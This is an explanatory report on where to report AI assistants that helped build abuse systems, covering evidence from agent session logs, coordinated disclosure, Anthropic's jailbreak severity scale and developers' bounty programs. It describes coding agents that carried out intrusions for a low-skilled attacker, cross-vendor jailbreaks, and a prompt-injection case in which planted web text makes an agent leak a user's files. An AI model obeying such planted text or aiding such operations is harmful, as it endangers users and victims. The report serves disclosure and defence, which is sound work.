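# Where to Report That an AI Assistant Helped Build an Abuse System

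## What has someone found when an AI assistant built an abuse system?

An AI assistant is a program, based on a large language model, that carries out requests written in ordinary language. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many assistants write software, and coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also run what they write, read the error messages and fix the faults. Most of this work is legitimate, but some people use assistants to make abuse systems, which are software or operations built to harm people or services, such as scam bots, stalking apps and malware.

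Building an abuse system no longer takes much skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who gave coding agents vague instructions and let them research targets, write the attack code and collect the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including state surveillance, extortion and a network of deceptive dating apps.

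Someone who finds that an AI assistant helped build an abuse system can tell the model's developer, the platform the system targets, a public authority or the public. The right choice depends heavily on what they found, and people describe three different discoveries in much the same words.

### A working system, a test result or a jailbreak

The simplest case is finding a working abuse system that someone else built with an assistant's help. Threat researchers, who study attackers, find many of these, often because the attacker was careless. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server from which an operator had scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900, with support from Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw. In the 14-company case, the attacker had copied his agents onto a hacked server. The server's owner noticed the intrusion, downloaded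 the attacker's entire working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group.

Staff at AI companies and online platforms find other systems by watching accounts. Someone deceived by a scam bot usually has only the messages. A colleague of the builder may have seen the code, or heard the builder boast about it, without meeting a victim.

The finding may instead be a test result, in which someone asks a model to build an abuse system, or a working part of one, and the model complies. Independent testers do this on purpose, and ordinary users sometimes do it by accident. The test need not harm anybody. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) includes one such test, run during an investigation of the Linux malware framework of the same name. The researchers gave a model the specifications that the malware's developer had accidentally leaked, and it began to produce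 code resembling the original in structure and content. This is good evidence of what a model will build from a finished plan, but weaker evidence that a model would have drawn up the plan, because the researchers did not test that step.

A single answer from a model is weak evidence of whether it will help build an abuse system. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that machine-learning models lack the "exploited" and "not exploited" states of ordinary software, and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a problem after a fix. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, who still obtained phishing pages and spyware. A useful test result therefore needs repeated attempts and a record of exactly which model answered. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a survey of reporting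 systems, found that developers want the version, the access route (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It matters because anyone who learns a reliable one can get forbidden help repeatedly, while a test result may concern a single request that got through once. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, and some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models. Security researchers and hobbyists find most of them by deliberate search, though a user can find one by luck. Longpre and colleagues recount that researchers repeatedly came to them with flaws affecting several developers and asked where to report them. The answer was often several places, because recipients do not pass reports on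 to one another by default. Jailbreaks are also awkward to handle because anyone who reads a full description of one can use it.

These discoveries can overlap. The saved sessions behind a working scam bot may contain a jailbreak, which a researcher may then test. But a working abuse system does not prove that anyone used a jailbreak. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that the operator's instructions to Claude read like an ordinary role-play or companionship service, and that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. This is capability misuse, the harmful use of something the model can do as designed. A report of it may contain no jailbreak and identify only an account to close and a pattern of use to look for.

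### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

Reporting forms sort discoveries under four terms, which Longpre and colleagues define as follows:

- A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate a policy, written or implied, on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system.
- An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.
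- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers favor this word.
- A vulnerability is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but security professionals use the word for threats to software security.

A scam bot is an incident if it has taken people's money and at most a hazard if it has never been used. The Hacker News (2025) reported on MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate malicious code. The researchers who found it saw no sign that anyone had deployed it, and it could have been a demonstration or a tool for authorized security testing.

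A test result or a jailbreak normally counts as a flaw, but capability misuse is harder to classify. Cattell and colleagues defined a flaw in 2024 as unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and a model that writes a sign-up form on request is behaving as its developer expected. The case probably qualifies under the broader 2026 definition, since something allowed a customer to violate the developer's usage policy. It fits the traditional security definition worst. The CVE program, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, looks for a weakness that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected product, and a romance scam damages none of these in the AI company's own systems. The label matters because reporting programs accept different categories.

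### What counts as evidence of AI involvement

Coding agents keep records on the machines where they run, and a saved session is the best evidence a discoverer is likely to get. Help Net Security reports that researchers in the 14-company case recovered more than 1,000 sessions containing the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and ten policy violations the agents had flagged. Sign-in files stored nearby can also help. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) lists some from Codex and Claude Code that may hold account identifiers, which the developer could use to find the right customer. These files may also hold live access tokens, so copying them carelessly can expose somebody's account.

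An account name in a log points to an account, but the account's owner may be innocent. The Claude installation in the 14-company case had belonged to a software developer, and the attacker kept other stolen installations in archive folders. Anthropic also describes criminals who used a stolen API key, the secret code a program uses to identify itself to a model provider, for about three weeks.

Session logs also do not fully show what happened outside the session. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs left behind by offenders, describes a mass-mailing operation whose logs confirmed that a model had written a set of campaign messages but not that anyone had sent them. In another case, the researchers found AI use throughout a criminal's servers, as well as payment records proving that the criminal really was mining cryptocurrency. But the recovered conversations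 did not show that the assistant had helped create the mining tools. Someone who reported that "AI built the mining operation" would have gone beyond the evidence.

Plans and instruction files can be nearly as useful as a full transcript when none survives. The developer of the VoidLink malware left such files in an open directory, including a 30-week schedule for three supposed teams. Check Point Research compared the schedule with a dated test file, which showed that the malware was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code about a week after the project began. The code also matched the written coding rules very closely. The researchers concluded from this that one person had probably directed an AI model to do almost all the work.

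API keys and prompts embedded in a program are evidence that the program calls a model when it runs, not that a model wrote it. They often identify the provider, and a key can also point to an account. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is no sign of abuse. A written prompt that describes the harmful task is much stronger evidence. The provider can cancel a key, but that may not stop the abuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examines PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a built-in prompt to a Gemini model and whose operators can replace its keys remotely.

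Builders' own statements are worth recording but may be unreliable, because people exaggerate to impress customers and lie to get past objections. The mass-mailer told his assistant that his lists were of former users of his own website, but Cisco Talos found that he had elsewhere described the same lists as other companies' audiences. A remark to a colleague is more useful if it includes the name of the assistant, an account or a date, because the developer can then check it.

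The style of the code is the weakest evidence. Models tend to write tidy programs with long explanatory comments, and they sometimes invent details. Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to develop one attack program, partly because its comments included a made-up severity score. That is about as strong as evidence from style gets, yet the researchers did not identify the model, though they doubted it was Gemini. Someone with only this kind of evidence does not know which developer to tell. Tidy code is also not a sign of bad intent, because honest programmers use the same assistants. People who judge only the finished program can also miss that AI helped write it. Before the planning files surfaced, Check Point Research's first *VoidLink* report attributed the malware to developers with a high level of technical expertise across several programming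 languages.

Anyone can edit a text file, including a log. The developer can often tell whether a logged session is genuine by comparing it with its own records, which outsiders cannot see. But sometimes the developer has no records to compare. Anthropic found one reseller hiding content by routing requests through a service that retained no data, and a builder who runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, does not need to use the developer's servers.

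### What each recipient can do

The four possible recipients hold different powers over the same abuse system.

| Recipient | What it can do that the others cannot | What remains out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Match sessions to accounts, close those accounts, change the model's safeguards | Software that already runs without its model |
| Targeted platform | Find and remove the fake accounts, warn the users who dealt with them | The builder's access to AI models |
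| Public authority | Compel companies to hand over records, seize equipment, prosecute | Direct repair of the model or the platform |
| The public, including the press and other researchers | Recognize the scheme in their own messages and systems, put pressure on companies that do not act | Private data needed to trace the builder |

Anthropic says in an Associated Press story, WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), that social media firms can detect an influence operation once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI developer may see it while it is being built. The developer has less control once a system is finished. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped the consultant's design work with Claude, but the platform runs on local models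 and kept operating.

### An example: the dating-platform tool

In a hypothetical case, a fraud investigator is tracing payments for a bank, and the owner of a hacked server lets the investigator examine it. One folder contains the source code of a tool that opens fake accounts on a dating platform and runs scam conversations with people who reply. The server also holds saved sessions in which a coding assistant wrote and repaired much of the tool, and a file listing victims' names, their private messages and the sums they paid.

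The dating-app network that Anthropic disrupted shows how large such a business can become. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The operator ran more than 20 apps of its own, whereas the tool in the example targets someone else's platform, whose staff may not know about it.

The investigator has found a working abuse system and, if the payments on the list are real, an incident. If the assistant refused at first and later gave in, the sessions may also contain a jailbreak. If every request looked like routine web programming, this is capability misuse. The investigator has not tested any model, so they cannot say whether the current version would still help. The account in the logs may be stolen. The model that chats with the victims may also be different from the one that wrote the code. The real network used Claude for conversation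 and other companies' models for images and for suggesting replies to its human workers.

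## How far do the rules for disclosing software flaws apply?

Security researchers have long reported software flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder tells the people who can fix the flaw, keeps it private while they work, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Most proposals for reporting AI misuse start from this procedure. Its private notice, deadlines and neutral coordinators work reasonably well for abuse systems, but its system for numbering flaws and its expectation of a completed fix do not.

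### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a web shop's software lets any visitor read other customers' orders. Under CVD, the case would normally run like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The first component of the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach the people who can help.
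2. The vendor acknowledges the report and tells the researcher when to expect news.
3. The vendor's engineers follow the researcher's steps to reproduce the flaw.
4. They rate its severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.
5. They write and test a fix.
6. From the first report onward, both sides observe an embargo, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before customers can install the fix.
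7. The vendor releases the fix with a public advisory, and the researcher is free to publish an account of the flaw.

The advisory normally carries a CVE number, which gives everyone the same name for the flaw. Cattell and colleagues explain that related catalogues identify the affected products and the type of weakness, so a company can quickly check whether it is exposed. In guidance issued with Japanese and Dutch counterparts, the American agencies CISA and the NSA treat assigning these numbers as a normal part of a disclosure program, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

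A coordinator can help when a flaw affects many vendors or when a vendor does not answer. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988. Its staff find the right contacts, pass the report on and publish their own advisory, but they cannot force a vendor to fix anything. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* draws on nearly three decades of such cases and concludes that no single answer fits all of them.

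Disclosure deadlines differ between organizations. CERT/CC's default is 45 days from the first report, and Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, sets 60 days, with a possible 30 more in special circumstances. HackerOne, which hosts reporting programs for other organizations, lets a finder publish after 180 days if the vendor has been "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline, according to its rule as quoted by SecurityWeek.

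All these periods are compromises. If researchers published a flaw immediately, attackers would learn of it before customers could protect themselves. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave the flaw open for years, and someone less scrupulous might find it. Project Zero cuts the period to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

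### Where misuse departs from a software flaw

Reporting AI misuse privately still makes sense, though the reasons depend on what was found. Other criminals would learn less from a public account of a working scam bot than from a published jailbreak, but the account warns the builder, who may wipe the server and switch accounts. For a test result, the need for secrecy depends on how easily someone could copy the prompt that worked.

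The person who built the abuse system is often the AI developer's own customer, which ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) does not cover. A software vendor usually doesn't know who is attacking its product, so it can only repair the product. An AI developer may hold the builder's email address, payment details and past requests, and it can close the account. But a report about a customer is also an accusation, and CVD has no step for hearing that person's side. The account in the logs may be stolen, so the developer has to check who was using it as well as what the model did.

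Vendors can be slower to acknowledge reports about AI than security researchers are used to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that many vendors want these reports sent through a separate channel, and that some exclude them from the response times they promise for ordinary flaws. A discoverer who hears nothing for two weeks may have used the wrong address or may be in a slower queue.

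Flaws are harder to reproduce in AI models because the models' answers vary. Cattell and colleagues draw a comparison with spam filters, which users expect to miss an occasional message. A report of one missed message is therefore of little use, while a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. The same applies to an assistant's answers, though the researchers acknowledge that some failures are unacceptable even once.

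Someone reporting a working abuse system does not need to reproduce it. If the AI developer kept session records, they show what the model did for the customer who built the system, even if the current version would refuse.

CVE numbers are a poor fit for flaws in machine-learning systems, and a worse one for capability misuse. Cattell and colleagues could point to only two that MITRE, which manages CVE, had recognized for such systems, one of them for a Proofpoint email security product. Researchers who found a way past Cylance's malware detector received a vulnerability note from CERT/CC, but no CVE number. The numbers are most useful when customers must find and update their own copies of a program. But an AI developer changes a hosted model on its own servers, often without telling customers which version they are using.

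The idea of a fix is harder to apply to AI. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly and are expensive or significantly reduce performance. It recommended that disclosures emphasize mitigations, which reduce the danger without removing it. Google has rejected disclosure programs for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

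Even a good defense against jailbreaks may do nothing to prevent capability misuse. Much of the dating-platform tool in the earlier example consists of sign-up scripts, message handling and a database. A developer that blocked requests for these would block a large part of ordinary web programming. Anthropic accepts blocking some legitimate work in cybersecurity, where it set Claude Fable 5's filters to stop penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and some harmless requests along with real attacks. It seems very unlikely that any company would do the same for web forms.

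Closing the builder's account is usually the better remedy, but the builder can open another, so it would be wrong to mark the case "fixed". A more useful closing record would list what the developer did, which version of the model was retested and how often the request still succeeded.

Even when no complete repair is possible, a deadline can set the date by which the developer must act or explain why it will not. For a jailbreak, something close to the usual 45 to 90 days seems reasonable. A scam bot that is already taking people's money resembles a flaw that attackers are already using, so waiting that long would be hard to justify.

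Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that AI companies have kept the secrecy of coordinated vulnerability disclosure but dropped its time limit. Under the older norm, the embargo lasted a few months, and the finder could still warn other affected parties privately. The confidentiality agreements for some jailbreak bounties have no end date.

### A jailbreak report that went to several companies

CERT/CC has already tried most of the procedure on jailbreaks. Two people separately reported jailbreaks, one that worked on eight popular assistants and another that worked on seven. CERT/CC notified most of the developers on March 6, 2025, but didn't notify Meta until March 18 or X until April 8. It published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* on April 25, 2025, so most of the companies had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

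The note includes no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. DeepSeek replied that it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. Its entry for one of the jailbreaks reads "Not Affected", although CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked. The two organizations seem to have disagreed more about what counts as a vulnerability than about what the model did.

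A coordinator and a deadline led to a public warning in this case, even though most of the recipients made no statement on the record. The warning has a CERT/CC reference number but no CVE number. CERT/CC reported that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the warning does not name them or describe the changes, so readers could not tell from it which assistants were still vulnerable to the same technique.

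### Attempts to adapt the procedure

CERT/CC staff had considered the numbering problem four years earlier, in a thought experiment that gave CVE numbers to flaws in machine learning (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly, as a violation of policy that need not come from a software defect, so a jailbreak fits fairly easily.

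According to Spring's summary of the work, academics already knew a lot about flaws in learning algorithms but had no clear way to communicate with the people who deploy and run the systems. Shared numbers for those flaws might have provided one. This argument is strongest for an open-weight model that thousands of companies run themselves, because each company needs to know whether its copy is affected.

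CERT/CC's later experience suggests that some of the difficulty is not new. Its staff listed the problems of handling flaws in internet-connected devices, based on a study in 2014 and 2015. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, from CERT/CC, says that many of the same problems affect AI systems. The institute that houses CERT/CC set up a separate AI security incident response team in 2023, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* covers its early experience. By July 2026 the two groups were reviewing reports of AI flaws together and arranging disclosure when they thought it was warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

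Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a more thorough redesign in 2024, called coordinated flaw disclosure. A developer would first publish an extended model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limits. A reporter would then try to show that the model had behaved outside this description, and an automated process would help verify the claim. An independent panel would settle disputes. The description could also expand to cover common uses the developer had not foreseen. A new catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, would list reported flaws, as CVE does for software vulnerabilities.

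The panel is the most promising part of this plan for capability misuse. A developer can answer that its model wrote a web form as intended, and the reporter now often has nobody to appeal to. But the panel would have to judge the case against the model card. If the card described only a general programming assistant, the panel might well agree with the developer. The reporter would have a much better case if the card expressly ruled out fake personas for deceiving people. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, the originator of the process said that it was mostly untested and that parts of it were being tried at a second public red-teaming event, where volunteers attack models to find problems.

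In September 2025 the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a more modest proposal in *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post about safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks. The agencies consider two kinds of program, which Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* calls Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Their advice draws on the NCSC's toolkit and on AISI's experience judging a large competition to break AI agents.

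The agencies want a developer to have mature security management before it invites reports, because otherwise it may mishandle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three further principles:

- The program should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what a successful report looks like.
- The developer should carry out its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launch.
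- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

This advice is sensible, and reporters could cite the unique identifiers when no CVE number is available. The agencies warn that sorting reports may take a lot of staff time and that having a program does not alone make a model safer. They left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models, how public the programs should be, and how to judge severity when nobody knows where the model will be used. Their principles also assume that someone has bypassed a safeguard. Someone who obtains a scam bot through polite, routine requests has bypassed nothing, so a program that followed this advice closely could reject the report.

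### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the US government had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anthropic worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to let developers and governments discuss the risk from a jailbreak in consistent terms. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each one to be several times more serious than the level below it.

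An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth of capability gain is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
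- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort somebody who already knows the jailbreak needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor may raise it if a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough to need its own response. Other reasons include that no defense will be ready soon, or that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

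*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The rule against lowering a level should make it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, think this is a real danger because developers grade findings about their own models, often against unpublished criteria. Even with the rule, a developer that sets the four initial scores can set them too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent body do the grading.

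A jailbreak scores 0 on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, so a discreet reporter's finding is rated less severe than that of a reporter who posts it online. This fairly describes the immediate risk, but a bounty that paid by severity would be poorly designed because it would reward the reporter who leaked.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021. According to *Log4shell*, a study of its effects on web security, the flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

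Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find this flaw. If no other tool or model could have found it at the time, capability gain would be high. The assessor would then score the other three axes and arrive at a serious level.

Suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today, and the model finds the same flaw. Scanners already detect Log4Shell, and its details are public, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the other tools available have improved.

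The CVSS score has stayed at 10 throughout because it measures what an attacker can do to a server that still has the flaw. The CJS level measures only what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options, so a low level is no evidence that an attack is harmless. The level can also fall to zero without anybody repairing the model, if rival tools catch up.

There is a good argument for measuring severity this way. Engineers have limited time, and blocking a request achieves little if the attacker can quickly get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to defenders. It wants them to be able to use Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that other widely available models can also find.

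### A scam that any model could have helped to build

The scale would not give the dating-platform tool a useful score, because Anthropic lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of its cybersecurity filters unless they involve malware or some other cyber element. It also lists captcha solving and evading bot detection, which a tool for opening fake accounts might need, as out of scope. Separate filters cover some of these activities, but Anthropic has not published a severity scale for them. By contrast, Anthropic counts stalkerware as malware and means to block it. The scope of the cybersecurity filters depends more on the technical method than on how badly people suffer.

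An assessor who applied the scale anyway would have nothing to score unless the builder had used a jailbreak. If so, the assessor would ask what the jailbreak gave the builder that other tools could not. Many assistants can write a sign-up script and a flirtatious message, so the answer would probably be nothing, and the case would be rated CJS-0. Even the large dating-app network that Anthropic disrupted might have received that rating. The rule for raising a provisional level would be of little use here, because Anthropic's examples concern dangerous technical outputs, missing defenses and combinations of jailbreaks.

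The rating would leave out most of what matters about a scam, including the number of victims, the money they lost and whether the system was still running. It would also miss the labor that the assistant saved. A romance scammer needs no expert knowledge, but each conversation takes hours, and a model can hold thousands at once. Mitchell reports that a jailbreak can count as severe if it materially reduces the time or resources needed for a harmful cyber task. The saved labor would then count if the scale covered fraud. But a comparison with other assistants could still cancel it out, since they would save the scammer just as much time.

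Another scoring system treats wide availability in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty program for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is the jailbreak's flexibility across subjects, and FD is the danger of the resulting outputs. A jailbreak that worked on every vendor and model would earn 4 points for reach alone (2.5 for vendors and 1.5 for models). Anthropic's scale has no axis for the number of affected developers, and an attacker's access to other capable tools lowers the level. 0DIN's approach would at least account for a weakness that the whole industry shares. But like Anthropic's scale, it scores jailbreaks, so it can't score a scam built without one.

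If every developer thinks a scammer could have gone to a competitor, none has a strong reason to act, and the scammer can use any of their models. Even if other models could have done the same work, a developer that closes the account interrupts the operation, and its records may help a platform or the police find the victims.

The gap also affects a large share of real cases. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that vendors and researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most recorded incidents involved content safety. A report about the dating-platform tool should therefore open with how many people the tool has contacted, how much they have paid, when it last ran and which accounts are still active, because a jailbreak score would omit these facts.

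## Which reports do AI developers accept, and on what terms?

A report about a customer who built a scam normally goes to the AI developer's web form or email address, and nobody offers money for it. The developer's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports within its published scope, is probably the wrong place for the fraud investigator who found the dating-platform tool. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for flaws in their own software and for a few narrow kinds of jailbreak, while Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs.

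The table compares the main channels. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceX are based mainly on an account from August 2026, and the Microsoft entry mainly on data that end in August 2025. A dash means that the accounts discussed below do not give that term.

| Channel | Accepts | Excludes | Entry and top payment | Confidentiality and promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, ways around account controls, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information | Jailbreaks; other flaws case by case | Public; $7,500 | — |
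| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Model-safety issues | Public; $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | — |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology test | Other jailbreaks | Approved applicants; $50,000 | Confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI content report form | Policy violations and illegal content | Copyright and trademark disputes, which have their own forms | Public; unpaid | — |
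| Anthropic public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks and other model outputs | Public, except people under US sanctions; top payment — | No disclosure before Anthropic's written confirmation; acknowledgement within three business days |
| Anthropic universal jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks on weapons of mass destruction | Narrower jailbreaks, other subjects | By invitation; $25,000 in 2025 | Confidentiality agreement, which continues after a fix |
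| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | — | Public; unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; reporter coordinates timing with Anthropic |
| Google | Security flaws, some abuse risks in product features | Jailbreaks | Paid program | No receipt for feedback given inside the product |
| Meta | Security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Jailbreaks and model content | Paid program | — |
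| SpaceX's AI division | Security flaws | Model issues, which go to an email address | Paid program | — |
| Microsoft | AI flaws, graded on a published severity table | — | Paid program | — |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on March 25, 2026, comes closest to a general program for reporting AI misuse. OpenAI (2026) created it for "meaningful abuse and safety risks" that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff can move reports between this program and the older Security Bug Bounty, so choosing the wrong one should not matter much.

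Much of the scope concerns agents, models that act on a user's behalf. Suppose someone asks an agent to read a web page, and text that an attacker planted there makes the agent send the user's private files to a stranger. OpenAI accepts a report of such an attack only if it works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else harmful, provided the reporter can show that material harm is plausible.

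The program also covers ways around OpenAI's account controls, such as evading a ban or defeating the checks that stop automated use. A scammer whose account OpenAI closes will want another one. If the investigator's server held a working method for opening replacement accounts, that method would probably be in scope, even though the scam would not.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, and it will not pay for results such as rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can respond with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It applied much the same test in 2023, when it excluded model safety issues from its first bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI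 will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A report of a specific missing check is therefore more likely to qualify for the exception than a report that a model will generally write scam messages on request.

Jailbreaks also fall outside OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers, in which OpenAI asks people to use "dedicated channels" for them.

OpenAI's maximum payment is much lower for safety reports than for security reports. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, put the top Safety Bug Bounty payment at $7,500. The security program is older and had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November, OpenAI raised its payments for security flaws but not for reports of scams. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more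 than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses for good reports and regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks through a private program. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement if OpenAI accepts them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing, doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and changed the target to GPT-5.6, with later models to follow. Earlier private campaigns covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Someone who accidentally finds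 a biology jailbreak can apply, but OpenAI must accept them into the program before it will consider the jailbreak for a reward.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The policy dated May 7, 2026 excludes "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic has also closed its older vulnerability disclosure program and redirects people who try to report there to the bounty.

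Anthropic accepts reports from anyone who does not live in a country under US sanctions or appear on a sanctions list. It wants steps its engineers can reproduce and a working demonstration. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and reporters give the company the right to use their material and share it with third parties as needed. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days and to protect the reporter's identity unless the law requires disclosure. It also offers conditional protection from legal action to people who follow its testing rules.

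Anthropic has published two email addresses for reporting jailbreaks and other safety issues. In its bounty policy, it gives modelbugbounty@anthropic.com and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety practices updated on July 23, 2026, it tells users to write to usersafety@anthropic.com. The Hub is the newer page, but Anthropic does not explain there how the addresses differ. The simplest precaution is to send a jailbreak report to both and mention this in the message. For a customer's abuse system, usersafety@anthropic.com seems the better choice, since there may be nothing to replicate. Anthropic makes its three-day promise in the terms for vulnerability submissions, so someone who writes to either address should not count on it.

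Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks only if they come from people it has invited. An earlier round offered up to $15,000 for attacks on a safety system it had not yet released. In spring 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 and asked participants to defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that apply a written list of principles about what content to allow (Anthropic, 2025). That round covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On May 22, Anthropic moved the participants to a new round on Claude Opus 4.

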